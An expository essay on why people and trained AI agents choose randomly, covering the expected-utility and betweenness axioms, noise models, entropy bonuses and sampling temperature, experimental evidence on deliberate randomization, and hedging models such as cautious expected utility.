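# When Trained Agents Prefer Randomizing, and What That Says About Their Objectives

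## Random choice and the preference for a random choice

Stochastic choice means choosing differently on different occasions from the same options, and people do it often. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 students repeated choices between gambles. In one question, option A paid 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens depending on the roll of a four-sided die, and option B paid 19, 32, 38 or 86 (20 tokens were worth a dollar). Neither is obviously better, and a student who picked A the first time might well pick B the next. Even when the students faced the same question three times in a row and knew it, 71 percent changed at least one answer, so forgetting does not fully explain the switching.

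Language models also change their answers. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) reproduces a game of twenty questions in which a user asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the thing to guess was relatively small. The model said yes, but said no when the user asked again after an identical conversation. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models choices between gambles, ten times each. The models mostly stuck to one answer, especially those trained in mathematical reasoning, but many were not fully consistent.

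Random choice can have different causes. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes three. A person's tastes may change from one moment to the next, the person may have stable tastes but make mistakes, or the person may want the choice to be random, which is called deliberate randomization. Someone who strictly prefers a random mix of options to every option in the mix has a preference for randomization. Expected-utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, rules out this preference. Trained AI agents often act at random too, sometimes because their training rewards it, which raises the same question of whether the randomness reveals an objective that expected-utility theory cannot describe or has another cause.

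### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as option A's 25 percent chance of each of four payments. A sure outcome is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. A mixture is the lottery that results from choosing at random between two or more options with stated probabilities. For example, tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B produces one lottery with a one-in-eight chance of each of eight payments.

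A utility function u attaches a number to each outcome, higher for better ones. The expected utility (EU) of a lottery p is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(p) = Σ p(x) · u(x), summing over all outcomes x.

A and B both have an expected utility of 43.75 for someone who values every token equally. If each extra token matters less to someone than the last, their utility might be the square root of the payment. A's expected utility is then 6.31 and B's is 6.36, mainly because B's worst payment is higher.

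An agent fits EU theory if it ranks lotteries by this number. The theory can also start from the ranking itself instead of from utilities. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four conditions, or axioms, on a ranking of lotteries (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022). Any ranking that meets them can be produced by averaging some utility function, which is unique apart from its zero point and unit. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Transitivity (if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r) and continuity (small changes in probability cause no sudden jumps in the ranking) matter less for randomization than the other two axioms.

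Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one at least as good as the other. If it finds each at least as good as the other, it is indifferent. Completeness rules out pairs that the agent cannot rank at all. Li concedes that this is an idealization, since people find some options hard to compare.

Under the independence axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, should not change which is better. If p is better than q, then a 30 percent chance of p, with r otherwise, is better than a 30 percent chance of q, with r otherwise, and the same holds for any chance above zero. This is the axiom people most famously break. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Both gambles include an 89 percent chance of nothing. If that is replaced with an 89 percent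 chance of $1 million, the second gamble becomes a certain $1 million and most people switch to it, although maximizing expected utility cannot produce both choices under any utility function.

### Why an EU agent never needs the coin

Take two lotteries p and q, and mix them with probability α on p. Then:

EU(αp + (1−α)q) = Σ [αp(x) + (1−α)q(x)] · u(x) = α·EU(p) + (1−α)·EU(q)

α·EU(p) + (1−α)·EU(q) ≤ the larger of EU(p) and EU(q)

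The first line only regroups the sum. The second holds because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number being averaged. The same argument applies to any number of options.

For the square-root chooser, a fair coin flip between A and B is worth 6.33, less than B alone. For the person who values every token equally, A, B and every mixture of them are worth 43.75, so EU theory permits tossing a coin, or picking A on Monday and B on Tuesday, but it gives no reason to pay for the toss. Agranov and Ortoleva offered their students a simulated coin flip between the two gambles for a fee of one token. With the fee, the flip is worth 42.75 to this person, less than either gamble. Adding a token to each of B's payments would also end the indifference, and this person should then choose B every time.

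The proof assumes that a coin toss followed by a gamble is worth the same as the single lottery with the same overall probabilities, and that the outcomes stay the same however the agent arrives at them. Someone who enjoys the toss, or thinks it fairer, can still satisfy EU theory if the description of each outcome includes the toss, as in "81 tokens, after a fair toss". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this kind of redescription and the longstanding worry that the axioms exclude nothing if every difference in procedure may count as a difference in outcome. Whether a preference for randomization conflicts with EU theory therefore depends on what counts as an outcome.

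### A weaker axiom that also excludes the preference

Many people violate independence, but a preference for randomization also violates a weaker axiom, betweenness. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty* (Dekel, 1986) replaces independence with this axiom. Under betweenness, if p is better than q, every mixture of them is worse than p and better than q; if they are equally good, every mixture is as good as they are. Independence implies betweenness (let the third lottery r be p or q), but betweenness also allows the Allais choices.

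Akita (2024), in *A simple proof of the representation theorem for betweenness preferences*, shows that the clause about equally good lotteries follows from the other one, given completeness, transitivity and continuity. Suppose p and q are equally good. Spoil q very slightly by mixing in a little of something worse. Now p is strictly better than the spoiled q, so a mixture of the two must lie between them. Let the spoilage shrink to nothing, and continuity squeezes the mixture of p and q to the same level as both. (If nothing worse exists, the argument runs the other way, with something better.)

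Lotteries over three outcomes can be drawn as points in a triangle, with indifference curves joining the points that an agent finds equally good. For an EU agent, these curves are parallel straight lines. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) explains that betweenness keeps the curves straight but does not require them to be parallel. For an agent to prefer a mixture of two equally good lotteries, its curves must bend so that the point halfway between the two lies on a better curve. Economists call preferences convex when such mixtures are never worse than their parts and are sometimes better.

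If an agent with complete preferences strictly prefers mixing, its objective is non-EU, meaning that no single utility function reproduces its ranking of lotteries by averaging. But an agent can have a non-EU objective without preferring to mix. In disappointment aversion, for example, outcomes below a lottery's overall value can carry extra weight, but the theory satisfies betweenness, so the agent never strictly prefers a mixture of two lotteries to both of them.

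People do not reliably satisfy betweenness either. Camerer and Ho (1994), in *Violations of the Betweenness Axiom and Nonlinearity in Probability*, report widespread violations in experiments, though less systematic ones when subjects see the mixture as a two-stage gamble. This is relevant here because a coin toss between two gambles is a two-stage gamble.

### Noise as the rival explanation

None of this bears on a person who merely wavers. The usual model of wavering is random utility: each option has a stable value, noise disturbs the values afresh on each occasion, and the person takes whichever option comes out on top. With one common choice of noise distribution, independent across options, this becomes the logit rule, also called softmax:

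P(B) = exp(v(B)/T) / [exp(v(A)/T) + exp(v(B)/T)]

Here v is an option's value and T, the temperature, sets the amount of noise. When T is near zero, the agent almost always chooses the better option, and as T becomes very large, the probability of choosing either option approaches one half.

With T set to 0.1, the square-root chooser from the earlier example, who values A at 6.31 and B at 6.36, picks B about 64 percent of the time and A about 36 percent. If the question is asked twice, with fresh noise each time, the two answers differ with probability 0.46. An observer sees someone who switches nearly half the time, even though this person has no preference for mixtures and every choice of A is a small loss by their own stable values. Any claim that someone randomizes deliberately has to explain their choices better than noise does.

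Even occasionally paying for the coin flip is compatible with noisy expected-utility maximization, if the noise applies to each option separately. If the same chooser is offered the flip for one token as a third option, its expected utility is about 6.25, the lowest of the three, but the logit rule still selects it about 17 percent of the time.

The answer is different under random expected utility, where the utility function itself varies from one occasion to the next and the agent applies the current function to all the options. Such an agent never gives anything up to have a coin decide, because the proof about mixtures applies to every function it might draw. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, prefer this model, partly because independent noise on each lottery almost never produces a ranking consistent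 with expected utility. They also describe how independent noise can look like a violation of independence. Shrinking all the chances of winning by the same factor also shrinks the gap in expected utility, so noise has more influence and the choice frequencies move towards one half.

Random utility does not fit all choice data. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested several models of stochastic choice on five language models' probabilities of judging one moral violation worse than another. A general random utility model fitted only 13 of 60 sets of choices. But this failure is poor evidence of deliberate mixing, because just reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the violations of it, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

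### Policies, entropy and sampling temperature

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks actions in each situation. A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions in one run. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every trajectory, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery over trajectories.

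The most common training goal, maximizing expected total reward, is then an EU criterion with total reward as the utility, so the proof about mixtures applies. If the environment is fixed and the agent can remember its run so far, no random policy beats the best deterministic one.

Entropy, the sum of −p·log p over the actions, measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With logarithms to base 2, a certain choice has entropy 0, a 99-to-1 split about 0.08, the earlier 64-to-36 split about 0.94, and an even split 1. Some training methods add an entropy bonus to the agent's reward, which changes the argument for deterministic policies. A softmax policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(value/temperature). This is the same formula as the logit rule, but here the designer may have intended the spread.

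Language models have a temperature too, usually set by the user or provider. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) explains that a model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and draws each token from a probability distribution, which the sampling temperature rescales. Suppose a model answers with a single token and gives B 64 percent and A 36 percent at temperature 1. At 0.5 the split becomes 76 to 24, and at 2 it becomes 57 to 43. At zero the model should answer B every time, even though the model itself has not changed. In practice, even zero does not guarantee repeatability. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that a model's choice probabilities varied between runs on the same prompt, possibly because of the provider's software. When a model reasons in text before it answers, each token of the reasoning is also subject to chance, so the final frequencies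 need not follow any simple softmax over the options.

An agent may take each action half the time without choosing randomly. Foster had Google's Gemma 4 reason through a game in which one player tries to match the other's move. In one version, the model played the matcher and took the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Foster had swapped the listing order in half of the prompts, so each action made up half of the pooled choices.

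### Three meanings of "objective"

The word "objective" can mean the function that developers use in training, such as total reward with or without an entropy bonus. It can also mean the ranking of lotteries that an agent's behaviour reveals, as in economics. Or it can mean whatever the trained system represents internally and uses to select its actions, if it represents such a thing.

Philosophers have long debated a version of the last two that concerns people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the view that utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, with the view that it is only a convenient way to represent preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that a suitable function exists but leaves open whether anything in the agent computes it, so it does not settle the debate.

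A trained agent's training function, behaviour and internal computation can support different conclusions about whether it prefers to randomize. Suppose an agent picks B 64 percent of the time and A 36 percent. If its developers included an entropy bonus, that exact split could be the best possible policy under the training function. The choice frequencies alone fit a strict preference for a 64-to-36 mixture and a simple preference for B plus logit noise equally well. The network might compute one score for A and one for B and pass them through a softmax, without representing the mixture or its value.

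## Experiments in which people choose to randomize

Economists have looked for settings in which people are less likely to randomize by accident, to separate a wish to randomize from noise. They warn people that a question will repeat, offer them a coin toss, or let them set the odds themselves. Most of these experiments pay for only one choice, selected at random. Someone paid for every choice could sensibly vary their answers to spread risk, as an investor does by buying several shares, and expected-utility theory allows that.

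### Repeating the question

In a study by Agranov and Ortoleva, published in 2017, students first answered ten questions four times each, with other questions in between and no warning about the repeats. Ninety percent gave different answers to the same question at least once. In a later part of the experiment, the students were warned that questions would repeat, then answered seven questions three times in a row, and 71 percent switched answers.

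In some questions one gamble dominated the other, giving at least as good a chance of reaching any amount and a better chance of reaching some amount. In the easy questions neither gamble dominated but one looked clearly better, such as 23, 23, 30 or 30 tokens against 5, 5, 5 or 31. The hard questions had no obvious winner, and nearly all the switching happened on them. When the same question was repeated in a row, 70 percent of students switched on at least one hard question, 6 percent on an easy one, and nobody where one gamble dominated.

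Random utility has trouble explaining this pattern if the noise has the same typical size for every option. Nobody switched on a question that offered a certain 98 tokens or a certain 103, a gap of only 5 tokens. But 48 percent switched on a hard question whose gambles differed by 7.25 tokens on average. Fewer people, 38 percent, switched on the question about gambles A and B from the previous section, whose averages are equal. Random expected utility fits this pattern better, because every utility function that a person might draw assigns more utility to more money. But it predicts that nobody will pay for a coin toss, and 29 percent of the students did so at least once, again mostly on hard questions. A noise model could still fit both the switching and the payments if the noise grew with the difficulty of comparing the options.

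Response times suggest that many students planned their answers. When a hard question came three times in a row, they took a median of 7 seconds over the first answer and 2 seconds over each of the others, about the time needed to move the mouse. When the repeats were spaced out, they took 10, 7 and 6 seconds, as if they were thinking the question through again. The students' answers to a final questionnaire, which Agranov and Ortoleva had two assistants classify, also suggest planning. Of 52 students who had switched answers on the consecutive repeats, 41 said they did it on purpose, six said they had changed their minds, and one reported being indifferent. Most of the 41 mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the options.

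Some of this deliberate switching may come from a mistake. One student hoped to "increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options", but when only one answer counts, varying the answers cannot raise the average payment above that of the better gamble.

Like forgetting, moods or tastes that drift over a session cannot explain why people switch between consecutive repeats. Learning is also a poor explanation, since people who were gradually discovering what they liked should have settled on their choices after forty rounds of practice. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data do not rule out random noise that affects each answer independently.

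They also ran three short follow-ups, each with one question asked three times in a row. Half of 26 Caltech students switched answers when the tokens were worth ten times as much. Thirty-four percent of 47 students switched when choosing between payments on different dates, and 42 percent of 57 students switched when dividing money between themselves and two others.

### Handing the choice to a device

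When the options include a coin toss or lottery, people can choose to randomize in a single answer, so experimenters don't need to repeat the question. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Flipping a Coin*, compared this method with repeated choice. They suspected that people sometimes leave a decision to chance to avoid feeling responsible for it.

In their first experiment, 69 students in Berlin chose twice between a €19 Starbucks voucher and a €14 Starbucks voucher with a €10 Amazon voucher. The first answer counted with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Anyone with a strict preference should have given the same answer twice, but 28 percent gave two different ones.

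A control group of 68 students chose only once and received their prize with probability 0.4. In this group, 81 percent took the package of two vouchers, compared with 64 percent in the first group's second answer, which also counted with probability 0.4. If each answer were the best option plus fresh noise, the two shares should have been similar. Students in the first group also tended to put the more popular prize first, where it had the better odds. Independent noise does not predict either pattern, and indifference is consistent with both but gives no reason to expect them.

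The second experiment used a €19 Amazon voucher and a €19 Starbucks voucher. Some students again chose twice, and 28 percent split their answers. Others saw four options on one list: either voucher for certain, or one of two lotteries, each giving one voucher with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. In this group, 53 percent chose a lottery.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the four options were lotteries and students who ticked a box at random would have chosen one half of the time. Many may also have cared little which of two equally valuable vouchers they got. The two formats offered the same four probability distributions, so someone with a fixed ranking of lotteries should randomize equally often in both. The jump from 28 to 53 percent must therefore have another cause, such as how the options appear on the page. Dwenger and colleagues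 think the explicit lottery made people more aware of the chance to avoid responsibility.

Presentation and subject matter strongly affect how often people randomize in other studies too. In their 2022 overview, Agranov and Ortoleva describe an experiment by Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher (2013) in which about a third of participants tossed a coin to choose between €7.50 for themselves alone and €5 each for themselves and another person. Only 6 percent did so when choosing between money and a mug for themselves. Permana (2020) offered a random draw under the label "I am not sure what to choose", and people used it less than 10 percent of the time.

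Someone who asks for a lottery only once may be indifferent between the options or answering carelessly. When other people's payments are at stake, they may also think tossing a coin is fair. Forgetting or a change in tastes between answers can't explain a single request.

### Setting the odds

If people want a mixture, they should care about its proportions. Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, gave 144 students in San Diego 79 tasks with a slider. Each end of the slider was a lottery over $2, $10 and $30, and each position in between was a mixture of the two, in steps of one percentage point. A pie chart showed the overall chance of each prize, so the students did not have to combine the probabilities themselves. There was also no coin toss, so students could not have chosen a mixture just because they enjoy tossing coins.

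Each slider moves along a straight line in the triangle of lotteries. Under expected utility, an agent should choose one end of the line unless the line has the same slope as the agent's indifference curves, in which case every position is equally good. Those curves are parallel, so mixing on sliders with two different slopes contradicts the theory.

Only one of the 144 students fitted expected utility, while 136 (94.4 percent) showed some preference for mixing. The 136 could include students who mixed by accident, because any position from 1 to 99 counted as a mixture, even if the student had aimed for the end and stopped at 98. But according to Agranov and Ortoleva's overview, roughly 45 percent of all choices in this experiment were mixtures, a share that such slips alone are unlikely to explain.

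The slider began in the middle, which might have drawn people towards mixtures. Feldman and Rehbeck hid the pie chart until students moved the slider, and made them type in their chosen position to confirm it. They also simulated people who hover around the midpoint or answer noisily, and found that the real students' choices came closer to a consistent ranking of lotteries than the simulated choices did.

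The students then made ordinary either-or choices on two of the problems, three times each. Those who had mixed on the slider were more likely to vary their answers, as we would expect if people use repeated choices as a makeshift way to get a mixture. Because this test used only two problems, Feldman and Rehbeck call the evidence suggestive and "far from the final word". They also point out that expected utility with additive random errors can predict the same choices as a model in which people deliberately give up some expected utility to get a mixture.

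The slider study does not show how much an option has to improve before people stop mixing it with the other. Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) measured this in *Ranges of Randomization* with a list of choices. Each row paired a gamble, an even chance of $20 or nothing, with a sure amount that rose from $0 to $20 down the list. Students wrote a number from 0 to 10 on each row to set their chance of getting the gamble instead of the sure amount, so 3 meant a 30 percent chance of the gamble.

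An EU agent can be indifferent on at most one row, because the sure amount rises from row to row while the gamble stays the same. Agranov and Ortoleva excluded 17 students who had chosen dominated options. Of the 148 who remained, 72 percent mixed on more than one row. These students mixed over a range of sure amounts that ran, on average, from about $5.30 to $11.90 and covered about half of the rows. When Agranov and Ortoleva counted only mixtures that gave each side at least a 40 percent chance, 53 percent of students still had a range, on average from $8.30 to $10.90. Students also completed two lists with other gambles, and only 21 percent had no range on any of the three lists.

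The ranges are also hard to explain as attitudes to risk. The gamble pays $10 on average, so mixing it with a sure $11 lowers the average payment and adds risk compared with taking the $11. A risk-averse person should not want that, yet 73 percent of the students with a range on this list mixed at some amount above $10. On an ordinary list, where they had to choose one side or the other, students typically chose cautiously, and 82 percent of those with a range switched sides at a point inside it. Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that people may be unsure how much risk to accept, and become cautious when they have to choose.

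Nine of the eleven possible answers on each row were mixtures, so careless answers would also have looked like randomization. But 85 percent of the students who chose mixtures over a range of rows lowered the gamble's share, or kept it the same, each time the sure amount rose. Careless answers would not be so orderly, and indifference on one row cannot explain choosing mixtures on nine or ten. The students may have valued the mixtures themselves or used the numbers to express how unsure they were, and the orderly answers are consistent with both explanations.

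### The same people across tasks

Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, in *Stable Randomization*, asked whether people who randomize in one task also do so in others. They showed students 20 copies of the same question on one screen and used a die to pick the copy that counted. They classified a student as a mixer on a question if fewer than 18 of the 20 answers were the same.

Some questions offered a choice between a sure $15 and a risky bet that paid $25 with a stated probability between 55 and 80 percent and $5 otherwise. Others offered two bets on the same numbered balls. In one of these, the better bet paid $25 on balls 1 to 15 out of 20 and $5 on the rest, while the worse bet paid $5 on balls 1 to 15 and $25 on the rest. The worse bet is dominated, and choosing it always lowers the chance of winning $25. The 84 students also played simple games, some against past players whose overall choices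 they knew and others against people in the room.

In each of the four kinds of task, between 64 and 76 percent of students mixed on at least one question. Fifty-two percent mixed in all four kinds and 17 percent in none, which is good evidence of a personal trait. But mixing with a dominated bet is hard to describe as hedging. On average, the mixers chose the better bet 11.6 times out of 20 when it won 55 percent of the time, and 15.5 times when it won 80 percent of the time. Those numbers are close to the 11 and 16 wins the better bet would typically have in 20 draws. The mixers seem to have been trying to match the pattern of wins, which psychologists call probability matching. They could expect to earn $17.14 on these questions, compared with $18.35 for the other students.

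Agranov and colleagues ran several variations to find out why people mixed. In the first experiment, each of the twenty answers had its own draw, so students might have switched because they thought a losing bet was "due" to win. For a new group of 84 students, a single draw settled all twenty answers. They mixed just as much, so beliefs about streaks are not the main cause.

In the most informative variation, 93 new students answered one copy at a time. After each answer they learned whether it was the one that counted, and they went on to the next copy only if it was not. They therefore always knew that their earlier answers no longer mattered. The share who mixed with a dominated bet fell from 64 to 41 percent. When the same students went back to twenty copies on one screen, the share was still only 45 percent, which suggests that some of them had learned that mixing was a mistake. The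 share who mixed between the risky bet and the sure $15 did not change significantly in either format.

This is better evidence of a real preference for mixing than the original high rates, because it separates the mixing that people drop when they consider one choice at a time from the mixing that persists. But about four in ten students still mixed with a dominated bet, so the procedure did not remove every mistake. Random variation from one choice to the next could also produce some of the switching between the risky and the sure option.

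Noise does not easily explain another of the results, though. When the students faced each question only once, more than 90 percent chose the better of the two bets, whatever its odds. If random disturbances caused the mixing, students should choose the worse bet about as often in a single question as in each of twenty copies, but they chose it more often in the copies.

A stable ranking of lotteries does not explain the mixing with dominated bets either. A student who splits twenty answers between bets that win $25 with 80 and 20 percent probability can get any overall chance of winning from 20 to 80 percent, in steps. With 75 and 25 percent bets, the range is 25 to 75. Someone who chooses a 60 percent chance from the wider range should also choose it from the narrower one, since it is still available and the narrower range adds no new options. Agranov and colleagues found violations of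 this rule in 82 percent of the comparisons that could test it. The students randomized on purpose, as most of them confirmed in a questionnaire, but no single non-EU ranking of the final lotteries fits their choices.

Another worry is that people who see the same question twenty times may think they are supposed to vary their answers. In an online version, Agranov and colleagues told 78 participants in bold red type that choosing the same bet every time would do the researchers a favour. These participants mixed about as often as 82 others who did not see the message.

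The trait may not extend to losses. Agranov and Ortoleva's overview mentions early results from another experiment in which people who liked randomizing over gains disliked it over losses.

### Outside the laboratory

German university admissions provide evidence from a decision that matters far more than a voucher. A national clearinghouse fills places in medicine and a few other subjects through several procedures, one after another. One gives places to applicants with the best school grades, and a later one lets universities apply their own criteria. Applicants submit a separate ranking of up to six universities for each procedure, all at the same time. If the rankings differ, an applicant's university can depend on which procedure places them.

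Among 224,016 first-time applicants, Dwenger and colleagues found that 64 percent submitted different lists for these two procedures. Most of these differences can be explained without randomizing. The grades procedure can reward applicants for leaving out a university that is beyond their reach, or for submitting a short list and waiting for the later procedure. Applicants who are sure of a place in the first procedure also have little reason to take care over the second list. Dwenger and colleagues removed the cases in which such reasons could apply, and 14 percent of the remaining 8,508 applicants still submitted contradictory lists. They estimate that at least a fifth of these ended up at a university they liked less than one they could have attended.

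Because each applicant submitted the lists simultaneously, the contradictions cannot come from forgetting, changes of taste or learning something between lists. Applicants could have misunderstood the complicated rules, although the remaining 8,508 were among the best students of their year. The 2014 working paper concedes that mistaken beliefs could explain the contradictions. For the final version, *Flipping a coin* (2018), Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker also surveyed applicants and concluded that the applicants had chosen the random allocations intentionally.

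In *Using Coin Flipping to Increase Charity Giving*, Zhang and Zhong surveyed 1,464 people on the streets of Singapore, paid them five Singapore dollars each (about US$3.70), and asked whether they wanted to keep the money or donate it. When people had to choose between a charity for Alzheimer's disease and one for diabetes, 52.7 percent donated. When they could also let a coin flip choose the charity, 63.5 percent donated, and 24.3 percent of people chose to use the coin. In another version, the experimenters doubled any gift to the Alzheimer's charity, which made the choice easier. Offering the coin then made almost no difference to donations (63.9 percent without it and 63.0 percent with it), and only 14.5 percent of people chose to use it.

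A laboratory version with 106 students gave similar results, and students who had taken longer over the hard choice without a coin were more likely to use the coin when they had one. Inconsistency over time can't explain the street results, since each person was asked only once. Indifference between the charities could explain why people accept the coin, but not why the coin makes them more willing to give. Zhang and Zhong think the coin relieves people of a difficult decision. Of the students who explained why they had used it, 58.7 percent mentioned indecision and 26.1 percent mentioned treating the charities equally. The donation rates can't show whether the coin increased giving because it saved people the effort of deciding or because they valued a 50–50 mixture of the two charities.

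In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) studied much larger decisions by inviting people to toss a coin when they could not decide whether to make a major change in their lives. According to Zhang and Zhong's summary, people whose toss came up in favor of the change were much more likely to make it, and reported being happier six months later. The experiment shows that people will let chance influence decisions they care about. It is weaker evidence on whether they want a mixture, because they could ignore the toss. The gain in happiness also suggests that many of them had been too reluctant to change, in which case the coin helped by pushing them towards the better option.

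## Hedging as an explanation: preferences that favour mixtures

An EU agent would gain nothing from the hedging that many of Agranov and Ortoleva's students described, but a non-EU agent might. Machina (1985), in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, suggested that someone with stable preferences may choose randomly because the best lottery they can get is a mixture. If their preferences are convex, a mixture of two options can rank above both, and they can obtain it by choosing each option some of the time.

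### Choosing the best mixture

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, develop this idea into a general model. An agent with options p₁ to pₙ picks the probabilities α₁ to αₙ that give the best overall lottery:

maximize V(α₁p₁ + … + αₙpₙ), where no α is negative and they sum to 1.

Here V assigns each lottery a number that represents its place in the agent's fixed ranking. The ranking is complete and transitive, and it places every lottery above those that lottery dominates, but it need not satisfy independence. The agent cares only about the final chance of each prize and gets no pleasure from the coin flip itself. If V is an expected utility, the agent randomizes only when it is indifferent between the options.

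An observer cannot see V, but Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show how to test the model from choices alone. Suppose an agent produces one mixture from menu A and another from menu B, though it could have produced the first mixture from B too. The agent must then like its mixture from B at least as much as anything available from A, so the observer can check that nothing in A dominates that mixture. The model allows exactly the choices that pass this check, extended to chains of menus. An agent in this model never puts probability on a dominated option, so the model cannot explain the students in *Stable Randomization* who mixed with dominated bets.

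To see how hedging works, suppose an agent judges outcomes by two scores, perhaps because it cannot decide between two utility functions, and values a lottery at the lower of its two expected scores.

| Lottery | Expected first score | Expected second score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Half A, half C | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Half A, half B | 6 | 6 | 6 |

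The agent always takes C when choosing between A and C, because adding any amount of A lowers the second score. When B is also available, the agent tosses a fair coin between A and B, and no other mixture does as well. If C has probability c, the two expected scores add up to 12 − 4c, so the lower one is at most 6 − 2c. The lower score reaches 6 only when c is zero and A and B have equal probability.

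### Why hedging violates regularity

Adding B raised the probability of choosing A from zero to one half. This violates regularity, the property that adding an option never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Random utility models satisfy regularity because if A is the best of three options under some utility function, it is also the best of any pair that includes it.

A random-EU agent uses one of the two scores on each occasion, with equal probability. Offered A, B and C, it picks A half the time and B half the time, just as the hedging agent does. Offered only A and C, it still picks A half the time, while the hedging agent never does. To tell the two agents apart, an experimenter therefore has to remove an option and offer the choice again.

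How often the hedging agent chooses an option also doesn't reliably show how much it likes that option. Suppose option D scores 14 and 3, which beats A on both scores, so the agent always takes D over A. When the alternative is B, the agent picks A 50 percent of the time but picks D only 42 percent of the time, because D's scores are further apart and it takes more of B to balance them. Under the logit rule, the agent would always choose the better option more often against B.

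Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that regularity violations are unavoidable in their model if the ranking is continuous and the agent ever randomizes for a reason other than indifference. They distinguish hedging from indifference by making one option slightly worse. An indifferent agent then drops the worse option, while an agent that values the mixture keeps mixing.

Their argument constructs a violation from two options, p and q, whose best mixture r is better than either, and a third option very slightly worse than r. With all three available, the agent ignores the third option because it can make r by mixing p and q. If q is removed, the agent can no longer make r, so it puts nearly all the probability on the third option and hardly any on p. Putting q back makes p more likely again.

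Experiments have often found violations of regularity, but hedging cannot explain some of them. People may choose p more often when the experimenter adds a decoy that is clearly worse than p but not clearly worse than q. A dominated decoy cannot improve any mixture, so the hedging model allows this effect only as a way of breaking ties. An agent can also randomize deliberately without violating regularity. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki describe agents that do this by maximizing expected utility plus a direct reward for spreading their choices, such as an entropy bonus.

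### Caution and sure payments

The general model allows almost any ranking, so it predicts little until someone specifies V. In an earlier version of the paper, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2017) develop a special case called cautious expected utility. The agent has a set W of utility functions and is unsure which to use. For each function, it works out the lottery's certainty equivalent, meaning the sure payment that the function rates as highly as the lottery. It then values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts:

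V(p) = the minimum, over all v in W, of v⁻¹(E_p[v])

E_p[v] is the expected utility of lottery p under v, and v⁻¹ converts this back into money.

In their example, the agent has two utility functions. One, u, counts each dollar above $5 as only 20 cents. The other, v, counts each dollar below $2 as six dollars. Lottery p pays $5 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, and lottery q pays $12 with probability 0.2 and $2 otherwise. Under u, p is worth $4 and q only $2.88, because the chance of $12 adds little. Under v, p is worth $2, because of the risk of getting nothing, and q is worth $4. The cautious agent values p at $2 and q at $2.88, and would take a sure $3 over either. When it can choose from all three, it mixes p and q, with a 36 percent chance of p, and this mixture is worth about $3.28. (The original example does not specify a currency.)

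A sure $3 is worth $3 under every utility function, so caution lowers the value of risky options only. This can produce the Allais choices, in which people switch to a gamble when it becomes a certain $1 million. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that, with finitely many utility functions, a cautious agent strictly prefers to randomize between some options if and only if it also favours certainty in this way. They cite some support from Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, in which random answers were correlated with Allais-type choices.

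But the agreement about sure payments also means that a cautious agent never strictly prefers to mix a lottery with a sure payment. Let c be the agent's value for lottery p, and x the sure payment. Take the utility function v that gives p its lowest certainty equivalent, so that E_p[v] = v(c). A mixture with probability α on p then has expected utility

α·v(c) + (1−α)·v(x) ≤ the larger of v(c) and v(x).

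Under v, the mixture is therefore worth no more than the larger of c and x. The agent's value for the mixture is the lowest that any of the utility functions gives it, so it cannot be higher. If c and x differ, every mixture is worse than the better of the two. The agent will mix only when x equals c, because it is then indifferent.

This is a serious problem for cautious expected utility as an explanation of the experiments, because students in both *Ranges of Randomization* and *Stable Randomization* often mixed a gamble with a sure amount. Adding more utility functions does not help, since the proof works for any set of them. The theory can still explain mixing between two risky options.

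### Other convex preferences

The obstacle is the conversion to certainty equivalents, not the caution itself. Suppose an agent ranks options by the lower of two expected utilities, as in the first example. Option A has utilities of 10 and 2, and a sure payment S has utilities of 4 and 8, so the agent values A at 2 and S at 4. A mixture of one third A and two thirds S has an expected utility of 6 under both functions, so the agent prefers it to either option alone. However, EU theory leaves the zero point and unit of each utility function arbitrary. Changing the units of one function could change which utility is lower, so this rule needs a reason for comparing the two scales.

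Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues mention another convex rule, which multiplies two positive expected utilities. It gives A a value of 20, S a value of 32, and the same mixture a value of 36. Changing the unit of either utility function doesn't affect the ranking, but moving its zero point can.

Rank-dependent utility uses one utility function but replaces, for each prize, the probability q of getting at least that much with f(q). For example, suppose utility is the square root of the payment and f(q) is the square root of q, so that a 25 percent chance counts as 50 percent. An even chance of $20 or nothing is then exactly as good as a sure $10. A mixture that gives the gamble with 29 percent probability and the $10 otherwise is better than both, and as good as a sure $11.72.

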